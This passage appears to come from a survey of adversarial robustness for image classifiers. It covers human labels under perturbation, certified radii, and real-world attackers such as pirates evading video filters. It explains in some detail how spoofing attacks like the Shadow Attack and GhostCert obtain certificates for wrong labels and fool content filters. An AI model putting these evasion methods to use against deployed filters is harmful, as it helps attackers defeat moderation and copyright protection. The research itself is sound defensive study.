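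People may mislabel an altered picture because it has become hard to read, rather than because it now shows something else. For the MNIST digits, which a member of the team edited by hand, people's confidence stayed high, at 4.19 out of 5. For the misleading CIFAR-10 pictures, it fell to about 3, from between 4.3 and 4.5 for the unaltered ones. Many of the misleading pictures had probably become hard to read, and Tramèr and colleagues' definition of label-change distance excludes that case. The hand-edited digits are therefore better evidence of a true change of label.

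A perturbation with a large norm can also leave the label unchanged. Sharif and colleagues reproduce slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 pictures that still plainly show the same animals, though they are at least 15.8 from their originals in l2, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 73 steps out of 255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested geometric patterns laid over photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Six people labelled 25 pictures at each level of difficulty and stayed above 93% accuracy at every level. Most of the five networks tested made sensitivity errors on these visible changes, often losing much of their accuracy from the easy level on, while one adversarially trained network kept much more of its accuracy.

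### Why no single radius is right

Tramèr and colleagues turned this mismatch into a general argument. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every picture is closer to all others with its label than to any with a different one. The goldfinch photograph shows that the l2 norm is not aligned, since noise slightly larger than the change that drew the pineapple would presumably still leave the bird recognizable. In a second example, a change of norm 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. The argument depends only on the label staying the same under noise, but they also call the noise on the goldfinch imperceptible. They did not test that, and at 12 steps per value people might well notice it.

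Suppose a distance is misaligned at x, and let ε* be the label-change distance there. Then there is a picture x₂ at distance ε* with a different label, and a picture x₁ farther away that still has the original label. A developer who wants the model's answer to stay constant within a radius r of x has two options:

- If r is at most ε*, the requirement does not cover x₁, so the model may get it wrong. That would be a sensitivity error.
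- If r is greater than ε*, the model must give x₂ the same answer as x. That is an invariance error.

A radius greater than ε* but smaller than the distance to x₁ allows both errors at once. The larger radius is worse, though, because it makes an error certain, while the smaller one only makes an error possible. A model that always agreed with people would make neither error, and its true robust radius at x would be exactly ε*. A good model is therefore still possible, but requiring a model to be constant within a radius cannot be enough to produce one.

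An aligned distance would solve the problem, but by the nearest-neighbour argument, building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between pictures with the same label and 1 between all others. Distances such as LPIPS can still be closer to human judgement than a pixel norm, but we can't expect them to remove every conflict.

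### The MNIST experiment

Tramèr and colleagues then looked for such conflicts in existing models. For each test digit, their automatic method searched the training set for a digit of another class that was close to it after small rotations and shifts. It then moved the test digit towards that neighbour as far as the limit allowed. They altered 100 test digits this way for each limit. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

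Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. All labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

| l-infinity limit | Success, automatic | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (77 steps) | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 (102 steps) | 37% | 88% |

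The results at the same limit differ so much, 37% against 88%, because the automatic method missed many label changes that a person could find. Its success rates are therefore only lower bounds on the share of digits whose label can change within the limit.

The network with 87% certified accuracy at radius 0.4 agreed with people on only 12% of the hand-altered digits but on 63% of the 100 automatically altered ones. It still gave the original test label to 96% of the automatically altered digits, and agreement was higher because people changed their own label less often than they had on the hand-altered ones.

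On automatically altered digits whose label had changed, networks trained to resist attacks matched people's new labels less often than an ordinary network did. The ordinary network matched them 33% of the time at a perturbation limit of 0.3 and 51% at 0.4, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 matched none at 0.3 and 16% at 0.4. The 0.3 figures rest on a few dozen digits at most, but a wider comparison of networks trained at limits from 0 to 0.4 also found that matches became less frequent as the training limit rose. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes it as an open question whether robustness to small perturbations carries over to large ones under which a model wrongly keeps its answer. On MNIST, training for robustness to small perturbations made models more likely to keep their answer wrongly under large ones.

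A model can ignore changes that turn one digit into another and still score well on the MNIST test set, because MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost entirely black and white. If a model first rounds every value to black or white, an l-infinity change below 0.5 to a purely black-and-white digit has no effect on it, but a person sees new grey strokes. Tramèr and colleagues give another example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. This number is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but within MNIST it predicts the class fairly well and hardly responds to changes of 0.4. The test set contains no digits that would reveal the mistake. Training on rotated and shifted digits made models agree with people more often, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than the ordinary network.

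### Does the problem extend to photographs?

MNIST perturbation limits are unusually large, so the conflict may not appear on other datasets. A change of 0.4 is 102 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale, compared with the usual 8 on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task where models had achieved strong robustness to such large perturbations, and they expected the conflict to appear elsewhere as models improved. Evidence from photographs now partly supports this expectation.

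Gaziv and colleagues showed ImageNet pictures to 119 online participants for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose one of nine animal classes. They perturbed the pictures by attacking ResNet-50 networks, some of them adversarially trained. Perturbations with an l2 norm of 30 (about 20 of 255 steps per color value), made using a network adversarially trained at norm 3, moved about 90% of people's answers away from the original class. When the attack targeted a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

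Other changes of the same norm had little or no such effect:

- Attacks on an ordinary network barely changed people's answers.
- Gaziv and colleagues estimated that random noise is harmless up to this norm.
- Blending the picture with a photograph of the target class did not make people choose that class more often.

A norm of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet pictures. It is also below the limit of 40 in Kaur and colleagues' search, which makes it more plausible that their pictures showed the target class. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave similar answers, so the short viewing time does not explain the result. The fixed list of nine classes is a bigger limitation because it gave people no way to say that a picture showed nothing clear. The 90% figure therefore mixes new labels with unreadable pictures. The 60% figure is better evidence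 that the perturbation introduced something new.

For current ImageNet certificates, the objection still mostly holds. With their most effective network, Gaziv and colleagues needed a perturbation norm of about 9 before people chose the target class in more than 10% of their answers, which is three times the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' results. Label changes within certified ImageNet balls are therefore probably rare, although a picture with a small or faint object could be an exception. The balls are also so small that they leave out a great many perturbations that do not change the label.

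On CIFAR-10, people sometimes disagree with the original label even at the standard perturbation limit of 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at this limit, then a record. They asked three members of their own team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, to label the 2,629 attacked test pictures that the network got wrong. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

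About 280 of the 10,000 test pictures had turned into pictures of something else, and about 440 had become ambiguous. Both numbers are small, but they probably underestimate what is possible within 8/255, because AutoAttack is designed to change the network's answer rather than people's. For any of the 280, a certificate of radius 8/255 would guarantee that the network gives the altered copy the same label as the original, which is now wrong.

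Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated that people would label 90.46% of all the attacked pictures correctly. The estimate assumes that people would correctly label every picture the network got right, and it does not measure how they would do if an attack targeted them. The researchers' formula for how accuracy grows with model size, data and computing power also levelled off near 90%. They take the match as a sign that the benchmark sets the limit, since no model can reach 100% if some of the required answers no longer fit the pictures. Leaving out the invalid pictures raised the network's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. Three raters from the research team are a weak basis for exact figures, and the pictures are thumbnails that can be hard to read even before an attack. However, the raters did much better on the unaltered versions, so the attack accounts for most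 of their errors.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar cases on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. With perturbations limited to 8/255, an attack turned a house into what both the model and most viewers called a road, and a sea into a mountain. The paper describes such changes as not infrequent but gives examples instead of a count.

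The distance at which the label changes also differs from picture to picture. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast pictures came to look like another class at perturbation limits where high-contrast pictures still looked like the original class. They judged this by eye, but it fits the grey-patch example, in which a small change is enough to move a patch near the cutoff across it. So a single radius for a whole data set will be too large for some pictures and too small for others.

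### Whose label counts

The label-change distance also depends on how many people have to agree. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement when calculating success rates, but used the most common label when comparing models with people. Bartoldson and colleagues kept the original label if a single confident person gave it, so a stricter rule would have made more of their pictures invalid. Near the boundary between two classes, individuals may see different things. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates pictures where a network is undecided, on the hypothesis that people will disagree about them too. When people disagree about a picture, its label-change distance varies from viewer to viewer.

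Human labels are also too slow and expensive to collect during training, so Addepalli and colleagues used a substitute. When their method trains on a strongly attacked picture, the target is a mixture of the network's answers to the original picture and to an even more strongly altered copy, rather than the original label. This mixture stands in for what people would see. In other training steps, the method uses LPIPS to find attacks that should not change the label.

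A network trained this way for limits up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10 labelled 80.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. Without the two features, that accuracy fell to 77.2%, while accuracy under a gradient attack at 16/255 rose from 22.7% to 24.9%. Accuracy under attack counts the original label as correct even when the attack has changed what the picture shows, so part of the apparent gain in robustness may be invariance errors.

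The network can substitute for people only if its answer is close to what people see. Reznik and colleagues found that robust networks and people disagreed about generated pictures. Because these pictures were not made by small changes to photographs, the disagreements are little evidence about pictures within 16/255 of a photograph, but they are a reason to doubt the network's answers for larger changes.

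## Attacks that obtain a certificate for the wrong answer

A system that relies on certificates usually rejects any answer whose certified radius is below a set minimum. This stops the classic adversarial example, which lies just past the point where the model's answer changes. Cullen and colleagues note in *Et Tu Certifications* that such a picture has a certified radius of about zero, which would probably prompt a closer look. To pass the check, an attacker has to change the picture more, until the model gives the wrong answer with a certified radius of at least the minimum.

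### How a true certificate can support a wrong answer

The grey patch has an average value of 0.6. The correct label is "light" for any average above 0.5, but the model uses a cutoff of 0.55. If an attacker darkens the patch to 0.549, a perturbation of norm 5.1, the model classifies it as "dark" with a certified radius of at most 0.1. If the attacker darkens it to 0.51, a perturbation of norm 9, the correct label is still "light". The model still classifies the patch as "dark", but now no further change of norm below 4 will alter that classification. A certificate of radius 4 would therefore be valid but support a wrong answer, which makes it a spoofed certificate.

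The certificate is true because it covers the area around the altered patch, where the model's answer is constant. Spoofing therefore differs from floating-point rounding, which can make a certificate false.

Two certified balls with different answers cannot overlap. If the original picture has a certified radius r and the attacker wants a spoofed certificate of radius s, the perturbation must have a norm of at least r + s. In the grey-patch example, that is 5 + 4 = 9. The perturbation in a spoofing attack on a certified picture therefore exceeds the original certified radius, and a higher minimum radius forces the attacker to make a larger change.

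The correct label must also stay the same after the change. Once the patch is darker than 0.5, "dark" is the right answer and its certificate is no longer spoofed. Likewise, if a search such as Kaur and colleagues' turns a photograph into a picture of the target class, the new label is correct and its certificate is not spoofed.

### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, were the first to attack the label and the certificate together. Their Shadow Attack sets no limit on the norm. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

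L(x + δ, wrong label) + a × TV(δ) + b × C(δ) + c × D(δ),

where a, b and c are weights. Against a smoothed model, L is the network's average error on 400 noisy copies of the altered picture, measured against the wrong label. Lowering it makes more of the copies vote for that label, and a larger majority gives a larger certified radius. The other three terms are penalties meant to keep the change inconspicuous:

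- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of the perturbation. It favours smooth changes over grain.
- C penalises the average change in each colour channel. Total variation alone would allow any uniform shift, because adding the same amount to every pixel creates no differences between neighbours.
- D penalises differences between the changes to red, green and blue. If all three change equally, a pixel becomes lighter or darker without a marked change of colour.

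A perturbation can satisfy all three and still have a large norm. Suppose an attacker lightens a 224 by 224 picture gradually, from nothing at the left edge to 0.1 at the right. The l2 norm of this change is about 22, but the changes to neighbouring pixels differ by only a ninth of an 8-bit step, so the result could pass for uneven lighting. Random noise of the same norm would change each value by about 15 steps, independently of its neighbours, and would look like grain.

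The colour penalty is also mild for small shifts, because it squares the averages. The gradual change has an average of 0.05 in each channel, so C is 3 × 0.05² = 0.0075. Ghiasi and colleagues gave C a weight of 1.0 in their main experiments on smoothing. The error term for a label with a probability of 1% is 4.6, so raising that probability can reduce the error term by far more than the brightness shift adds to the penalty.

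The attack ran for 300 steps towards each wrong class it tried and kept the best result. The version that forced equal changes to the three colour channels succeeded on 98.5% of the validation images for which the smoothed model gave an answer. Another version, which only penalised unequal changes, succeeded on all of them. In one ImageNet example, the model classified an altered photograph of a macaw as a bucket with a certified radius of 0.24, compared with 0.13 for the unaltered photograph.

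| Data set | Noise σ | Mean certified radius, natural pictures | Mean certified radius, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that their altered pictures received larger certified radii on average than natural ones. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the two averages are almost equal at σ = 0.25, and the altered pictures' average is nearly 40% lower at the higher noise levels. One possible reason is that the attack tried every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but, to save computing time, only ten on ImageNet. Getting a picture of a macaw certified as another kind of parrot may be easier than getting it certified as any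 of ten arbitrary classes. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the higher noise may also have contributed.

The ImageNet difference matters for a system that requires a minimum radius. If the radii at σ = 0.5 follow bell curves with the reported means and spreads, a minimum of 0.6 would reject about seven in eight of the altered pictures, but also about half of the natural ones.

Training a smoothed model on adversarial examples did not help much. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it raised the mean certified radius from 0.47 to 0.60 on natural images, but the mean for altered images stayed at 0.65.

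Ghiasi and colleagues used example pictures to show that the changes are hard to see and did not test this with participants, so the evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for their claim about certificates. The smoothness penalties make it unlikely that the attack redraws the object, so most of the new labels are probably wrong, but this conclusion also relies on inspecting the images.

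### Spoofing interval certificates

Certificates can be spoofed even when they don't rely on smoothing's random votes. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, a method that uses interval bounds to train networks for l-infinity certificates. They computed the attack's loss, L, from those bounds and searched for an image with a wrong label that would hold even in the worst case within the surrounding interval box.

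The tests covered 17 network architectures on CIFAR-10, each trained for two radii. The table compares the share of natural images that the networks label correctly and certify with the share of altered images that they mislabel and certify. Each figure is an average over the networks in the group.

| Certified radius | Networks | Natural, correct and certified | Altered, wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
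| 2/255 | 9 small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 29% | 33% |

In all four groups, the attacker obtained certificates for wrong answers more often than natural pictures received them for right ones. The paper's text gives the attack a success rate of roughly 15% at radius 2/255, but the paper's detailed results, which the table uses, imply about 50%.

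The success rates may still overstate the attack's effectiveness, because they count every altered picture with a certified wrong label, whether or not the network had labelled the original correctly. Some originals may already have had certified wrong labels before the attack.

Ghiasi and colleagues report that the failure rate was about 50% higher on average for an attack aimed only at the label. Applying that increase to the figures in the table would leave roughly a fifth to a quarter of the pictures with spoofed certificates at radius 2/255 and almost none at 8/255. Attacks therefore seldom obtain large certificates unless they are designed to.

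### GhostCert: smaller changes in chosen regions

The Shadow Attack is not designed to keep the norm small, so its results don't show how large a perturbation spoofing requires. In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (AAAI 2026), Vo, Haq and colleagues set explicit l2 limits of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Spread over a whole 224 by 224 image, these limits correspond to average changes of 1.3 to 6.6 steps per channel value on the 0 to 255 scale.

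Their attack, GhostCert, changes only the parts of a picture that matter most to the classifier. It first computes a saliency map, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for its influence on the answer. A separate program then divides the picture into regions that follow the outlines of objects. Each region gets the score

(total saliency inside the region) / (area of the region + total saliency of the picture),

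and the attack keeps the five regions with the highest scores. The area in the denominator stops a huge region from winning merely because it covers everything. Within the chosen regions, GhostCert runs projected gradient descent on the average error over noisy copies. It rescales the perturbation to the full limit at every step, so it does not look for the smallest change that would work.

The attacker knew the network and the noise level. Vo and colleagues used 100 correctly classified and certified ImageNet pictures for each combination of network and noise. They attacked three smoothed defences:

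- a single ResNet-50;
- an ensemble that averages the scores of three ResNet-50 networks, trained to give consistent answers under noise;
- DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before a large transformer network labels the picture.

In one example, GhostCert used a perturbation of norm 4, while the Shadow Attack used one of norm 13.28. The original photograph had a certified radius of 0.40, and the altered copies had radii of 1.23 under GhostCert and 1.14 under the Shadow Attack. In a second example, the norms were 6 for GhostCert and 12.94 for the Shadow Attack, and both attacks obtained a radius of 1.23 for a picture whose original radius was 0.58.

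The radius of 1.23 recurs because it is the largest that Vo and colleagues' settings allow. They certified each picture with 1,000 noisy copies and a 0.1% error allowance, so even when every copy gets the same label, the certified radius is only 2.46σ, or 1.23 at σ = 0.5. The classifier apparently gave every noisy copy of these pictures the wrong label. Requiring a minimum radius cannot filter out such pictures, because no unaltered picture could get a larger radius at that noise level and sample size.

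In these examples, GhostCert has an l2 limit and the Shadow Attack has none, so comparing their norms favours GhostCert. Vo and colleagues therefore also tested a version of the Shadow Attack with the same limits. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert made the ensemble misclassify nearly 100% of the pictures, while both versions of the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attacker had to obtain a certificate for one particular wrong label, GhostCert succeeded on more than 80% of the pictures and the Shadow Attack on just over 20%. Against DensePure at the same noise level, GhostCert's success rate ranged from 30% to 100% depending on the limit, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack.

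The targeted results measure spoofing better because they count only pictures that received a certificate for the chosen label. The formal definition for untargeted attacks counts every picture that the model no longer certifies under its original label, which would include abstentions.

More noise in the vote made spoofing harder. In a small test on 20 pictures with the ensemble at σ = 0.5, GhostCert obtained no certificates for a chosen label at norm 2 and succeeded on 30% of the pictures at norm 10. At σ = 1.0, all the attacks on the ensemble produced smaller radii than those of the original pictures, while at lower noise levels the spoofed radii were often close to the originals or larger. Against DensePure, GhostCert's radii were about the same as the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller, so its advantage there was its higher success rate.

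Vo and colleagues used the same 20 pictures to compare ways of choosing where to make the changes. With a limit of 10, untargeted attacks succeeded on 90% of the pictures when they changed the salient regions, but on only 45% when they changed five regions picked at random. Attacks aiming for a chosen label succeeded on 30% with the salient regions and 0% with the random ones. Changing a random half of all the pixels also succeeded on 90% in untargeted attacks, but on only 5% for a chosen label. These rates are imprecise because they come from only 20 pictures.

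Some failed attacks still disrupted the system by making it abstain. The table gives the share of pictures on which a targeted GhostCert attack made the single network abstain.

| l2 limit | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 84% | 8% |
| 4 | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| 6 | 16% | 52% | 21% |
| 8 | 4% | 38% | 34% |
| 10 | 2% | 45% | 45% |

Vo and colleagues attribute the high abstention rates to pictures that the attack has moved close to a boundary between classes, but not far enough past it to get a certificate. This fits the results at σ = 0.5, where abstentions mostly fall as the limit rises and more attacks reach their target. At σ = 1.0, the rates are low at small limits simply because a small change seldom moves the vote far enough to matter. Abstaining avoids a wrong answer, but an abstention rate of 84% may be enough for an attacker who wants to put a system out of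 action.

### The survey of GhostCert's pictures

Vo and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible and support this with an online survey. For each l2 limit, participants saw ten pairs of altered pictures, each with one made by GhostCert and one by the Shadow Attack, in random order. Vo and colleagues included an obvious manipulation in one pair per set to check attention, and excluded people who answered at random or finished in under a minute.

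Participants chose GhostCert's picture as more natural in 74% of cases at limit 2, 69% at 4, 58% at 6, 60% at 8 and 62% at 10. The expected figure would be 50% if the two attacks looked equally natural.

This is evidence that GhostCert's pictures look better than the Shadow Attack's, but not that people fail to notice the changes. Both pictures in every pair were altered, so a participant could find both obviously manipulated and still prefer one. A test of visibility would pair altered pictures with unaltered ones and count false alarms, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in their study of perceptual distances.

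Whether a viewer can see GhostCert's perturbations seems to depend on the limit set on their l2 norm. Sen and colleagues found visibility thresholds at l2 norms of about 2 to 4 for changes to part of a picture or to scattered pixels, and GhostCert also concentrates its changes in part of the picture. At a limit of 2, many of its perturbations may be invisible, while at 8 or 10 a viewer who has the original for comparison would probably see most of them. A viewer who has only the altered picture would find the changes harder to spot and may miss even visible ones.

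The new labels are probably errors in most cases, because most of GhostCert's perturbation limits are below the norm of about 9 that Gaziv and colleagues needed to get people to choose a target class.

### What a certificate reveals about an attack

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that certificates do not distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones. They call this the paradox of "detection without distinction". A certificate depends only on the model and the pixel values it receives, not on how those values were produced. If a camera and an attacker produce the same pixel values, both images get the same prediction and the same certified radius.

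Their constant classifier, with its fixed 75% vote, is the extreme case. The smoothing formula gives clean pictures, attacked pictures and random noise the same radius of 0.67σ, so a user cannot tell them apart by radius.

Real models are not constant, so the theorem allows clean and attacked images to have different average radii, as they did for the Shadow Attack on ImageNet. A system could use that difference as a statistical clue that an image has been attacked. But the clue is based on experience with particular attacks rather than on the proof, and it disappears when an attacker succeeds in obtaining large radii.

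The interval results show that accepting only certified answers may do little to reduce the share of attacked pictures. Suppose one in ten pictures reaching the large 2/255 networks comes from a Shadow Attack. Of every 1,000 pictures, the 900 clean ones yield about 415 certified right answers, and the 100 attacked ones yield about 50 certified wrong answers. Leaving aside any clean pictures with certified wrong answers, about 11% of the certified answers would then be wrong because of an attack, close to the 10% of all pictures that were attacked. Cullen and colleagues warn that users may expect more than this from the word "guaranteed".

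### Where the defenders' reply holds

Defenders can reply that a certificate on a received picture does not prove that the answer is correct. The usual measure, certified accuracy, starts from clean test pictures whose labels are known. A model with a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1 answers at least 37% of the test pictures correctly under every attack of norm below 1. Spoofing attacks do not lower that number, because the model gives no wrong answers within radius 1 of those pictures, and an attack needs a larger perturbation to get a wrong answer certified.

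The reply is right about what the experiments measure. Their result carries over to deployment if the pictures there resemble the test pictures and the attacker stays within the radius. Even then, it is a rate for the whole stream and does not show which answers are correct. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between guarantees established before deployment and guarantees for an input that may already be corrupted. They note that researchers working on this kind of theory assume the model labels the clean picture correctly.

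A certificate on a single received picture can also be useful if the attacker has a known limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues consider a user who receives a picture z with a certified radius of r, when an attacker could have moved it by at most r. The clean original then lies inside the certified ball around z, so the model would have given it the same answer. The user does not need to know whether an attack took place. For pictures, the original is within r of z whenever z is within r of the original, but this symmetry does not hold for all inputs. If an attacker can insert words into a text, the certificate must cover deleting words from the text that arrives.

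This argument guarantees only the answer the model would have given to the clean picture, which may be wrong. It also requires the certified radius at z to be at least as large as the attacker's limit. GhostCert's example had a certified radius of 1.23 and a perturbation of size 4, so the clean picture lay far outside the certified ball.

If the clean image also has a certificate, the protection extends to larger perturbations. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proves that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be used to detect attacks up to distance ε, by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled point within ε/2.

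Suppose the classifier correctly labels every point within ε/2 of a clean picture x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε, to z. If the detector accepts z, every point within ε/2 of z has the same label as z. The point halfway between x and z is within ε/2 of both, so it has the correct label, and therefore so does z. An attack of this size thus leads to either the correct label or a rejection.

In practice, a certificate can replace the search for a differently labelled point. Based on Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a system that accepts only certificates of radius 1 or more would be safe against attacks of norm up to about 2 on 37% of the test pictures. Protection against attacks of norm 4, as in GhostCert's example, requires a radius of 2, which they reached for 19% of the pictures. Protection against the Shadow Attack's norm of 13.28 requires a radius of 6.6, well above what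 their procedure can certify even at σ = 1.0.

The detector also rejects clean pictures that fail the test. Tramèr points out that it answers correctly on clean pictures only as often as the original classifier does under attack at ε/2. A certified detector may answer correctly even less often, because a proof can fail on a picture that is robust.

Tramèr proves that a detector, a separate program that spots attacked pictures, can be turned into a robust classifier. If the detector works up to distance ε, the classifier is robust at ε/2. When the detector rejects an altered picture, the classifier searches within ε/2 for an input that the detector accepts, and copies its label. The clean original lies within that distance, so the search always finds something. Everything it can find is within ε of the original, where the detector accepts only inputs with correct labels. The search is far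 too slow to use, but it means that a strong claim about detection implies an equally strong claim about classification. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Later tests broke many of these detectors.

The same logic applies to attackers with limits other than a norm. In a patch attack, the attacker can change the pixels inside one small square as much as they like. A patch of 16 by 16 colour pixels can be plainly visible and have an l2 norm of almost 28, far larger than any certified l2 radius on ImageNet. Some defences cover parts of the picture with masks, chosen so that for any possible patch, at least one mask hides it. They certify a picture if the network gives the same label under every pair of masks.

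Zhou and colleagues prove that such a defence never certifies a wrong label for a patched picture if the clean original had a certificate and the patch is within the limit. One mask hides the whole patch, so the patched picture looks identical to the original under that mask and gets the original label. If the unmasked patched picture gets a wrong label, the two labels differ and the defence does not certify it.

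It also means that such a picture never gets a certificate, even when the defence has recovered the right label. Zhou and colleagues' own method, MRCert, uses up to four masks at once and applies different conditions to pictures that seem clean and pictures that seem patched. On ImageNet with a patch size of 16 pixels, it reached a certified accuracy of 35.1% on attacked pictures, where the leading earlier method failed completely. The proof assumes that every picture is either clean or carries a single patch within the size limit. The guarantee does not cover larger patches, just as an l2 certificate does not cover GhostCert.

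## Evidence from use: which attackers are limited by a norm

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker had to start from a given image and keep the norm of the change within a limit. Attackers outside the laboratory rarely face either constraint. Gilmer and colleagues found the same constraints in well over fifty papers on defences, then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey them.

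How much a visible change hinders an attacker depends on who looks at the input, whether the attacker has to start from a particular input, and what the altered input still has to do. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can add an odd border because viewers who want to see the fight will put up with it, while someone trying to unlock a stolen phone has no audience to notice the change.

### Five kinds of attacker

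Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they are free to submit.

| Attacker's input | Starts from a given input? | What limits the attacker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | yes | nobody may be able to tell the result from the original | none found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | yes | the same content must survive | pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | no | the input must look genuine to a person | disguise at a guarded entrance |
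| Content-constrained input | no | the input must carry a certain kind of content or do a certain job | spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | no | nothing | stolen phone with face unlock |

A norm limit fits the top row best, because two pictures are indistinguishable when the norm of their difference is small enough. But Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling example for that row. Many attackers would benefit from a less noticeable change, which is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone detects it. If they can't find one, they can still make a more obvious change or start from another input.

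Distance from an original may not matter even when people are watching. At the guarded entrance, cameras compare visitors with a list of banned faces, while guards check that every visitor's face is visible and that nobody behaves oddly. The guards don't know the banned people, so a banned visitor can wear any disguise that passes for a real face, however different it is from the face underneath.

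Altered stop signs are a common motivation for research on small perturbations, because a self-driving car that misreads one could crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it over. Either attack works in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since some blow over in the wind.

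Gilmer and colleagues call their cases sketches and accept that a scenario requiring indistinguishability might still emerge. Under their argument, anyone who claims that a norm limit describes a real attacker has to prove it. The three settings below come from more recent work, and none provides that proof.

### Content filtering: the copy has to serve its audience

The best-documented recent case is piracy on YouTube. Adalytics, which studies advertising campaigns for clients, investigated advertisements that ran next to possibly stolen videos. TechSpot reports that Adalytics found more than 9,000 alleged copyright violations with over 250 million views in total, including full-length films uploaded between July 2024 and May 2025. According to The San Juan Daily Star, uploaders cropped films and manipulated the footage to get past YouTube's detection tools. AdExchanger describes college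 football streams that zoomed in and out of focus, or blurred and changed colour, about every five minutes, apparently for the same reason.

These uploaders are content-preserving attackers. Their changes are plainly visible, and the view counts suggest that the audience didn't mind. The reports do not establish which changes defeated the detection tools, or how many altered videos the tools caught.

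Such changes are very large when measured by a norm. Putting a black border 10 pixels wide over the edge of an evenly grey 224 by 224 picture with values of 0.5 changes 25,680 values by 0.5 each, which gives an l2 norm of 80. The largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results was 3.

The same filter may face attackers with different limits. Someone who wants to harass a particular person needs a picture that still clearly shows that person. Someone who wants to get any offensive picture onto a site can keep choosing new ones until one passes, so there is no original from which to measure a distance.

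*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) certifies a filter that classifies a picture and its text together. The 400 test cases were built from hateful memes, and in each one the filter classified the picture and the text as safe separately but unsafe together. The attacker tries to get the combination classified as safe, and may both change the picture within an l2 limit and append a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the text.

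Smoothing adds Gaussian noise to the image and randomly replaces tokens in the appended part of the text. On the 100 examples that at least one of the compared methods could certify, the average certified image radius was 3.99 when the text was fixed and 3.76 when the attacker could append one token. With five or more appended tokens, almost no certificates remained, even for tiny changes to the image. Most sentences are longer than five tokens, so the certificate usually doesn't cover an attacker who can add a sentence.

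The image radii are this large partly because the filter returns "unsafe" whenever the estimated share of "unsafe" votes exceeds 0.0046%, instead of requiring a majority. At σ = 1.0, lowering the threshold from a half to this level adds 3.9 to the certified radius of an "unsafe" result. It also increases the risk of false alarms, because a single "unsafe" vote among 10,000 noisy copies is enough to exceed the threshold.

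Delattre and colleagues express the gap between certificate and attacker as two limits, one for the image and one for the text. They also tested attacks beyond those limits on 20 examples. With four more tokens than the certificate allowed, the attack raised the "safe" score to about 90%, but overturning the answer would take more than 99.995%. They define this score as the share of trials in which the attack crossed the decision threshold. That cannot be right, because attacks within the certified limits scored 74%, which would mean they had broken many certificates. The score makes sense only as the average share of "safe" votes. If so, the filter resisted somewhat more than the proof guarantees, at least against this attack.

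### Image matching: the copy has to stay useful

Platforms also look for copies of particular pictures, such as known harmful or copyrighted ones. A perceptual hash turns a picture into a short code, so that similar pictures get similar codes. The platform compares each upload's code with its stored codes and reports a match if any of them is close enough. An attacker wants to alter a copy of one of these pictures until its code no longer matches, while keeping the copy useful for its purpose.

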